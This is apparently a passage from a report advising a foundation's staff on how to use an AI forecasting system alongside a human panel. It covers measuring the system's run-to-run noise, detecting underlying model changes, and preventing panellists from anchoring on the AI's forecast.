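| Judge what depends on what, and whether a grant would help | People | Some evidence that AI is weaker on conditional questions, none on causal ones |
| Give the probability of a verified limit by the end of 2028 | People, with the AI figure reported separately | Conjecture, since no contest covers such questions |

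For the near-term signs, staff could run a system five times every Monday and record the average forecast. They need to know how much the system's forecasts vary when there is no news. If runs on the same day have a standard deviation of 6 points, an average of five has a standard error of 6/√5, or about 2.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.8 points. A change of less than about 8 points could easily be noise. Staff should compare each Monday's average with the one from the day the panel last answered, because week-to-week comparisons would miss a steady drift of two points a week.

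When the change is larger, staff should read the events the system cites and ask the relevant panellists for new forecasts, rather than substitute the AI's number for the panel's. They should also check whether the system itself has changed, since a developer may have replaced the underlying model. If both versions are available, staff can run them on the same day to see how much of the change in the forecast came from the replacement.

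Panellists shouldn't see the AI's forecast before making their first private estimates, or they may anchor on it. This is hard to enforce because many forecasters already use AI for research, and Riviere treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster. If eight of the foundation's 12 panellists consult the same chatbot beforehand, the average will include its forecast eight times, each recorded as a person's estimate. Staff should ask all panellists which systems they used and whether they saw a probability. They could also ask for the first estimate at the end of the screening call, before panellists have had time to look up a probability.
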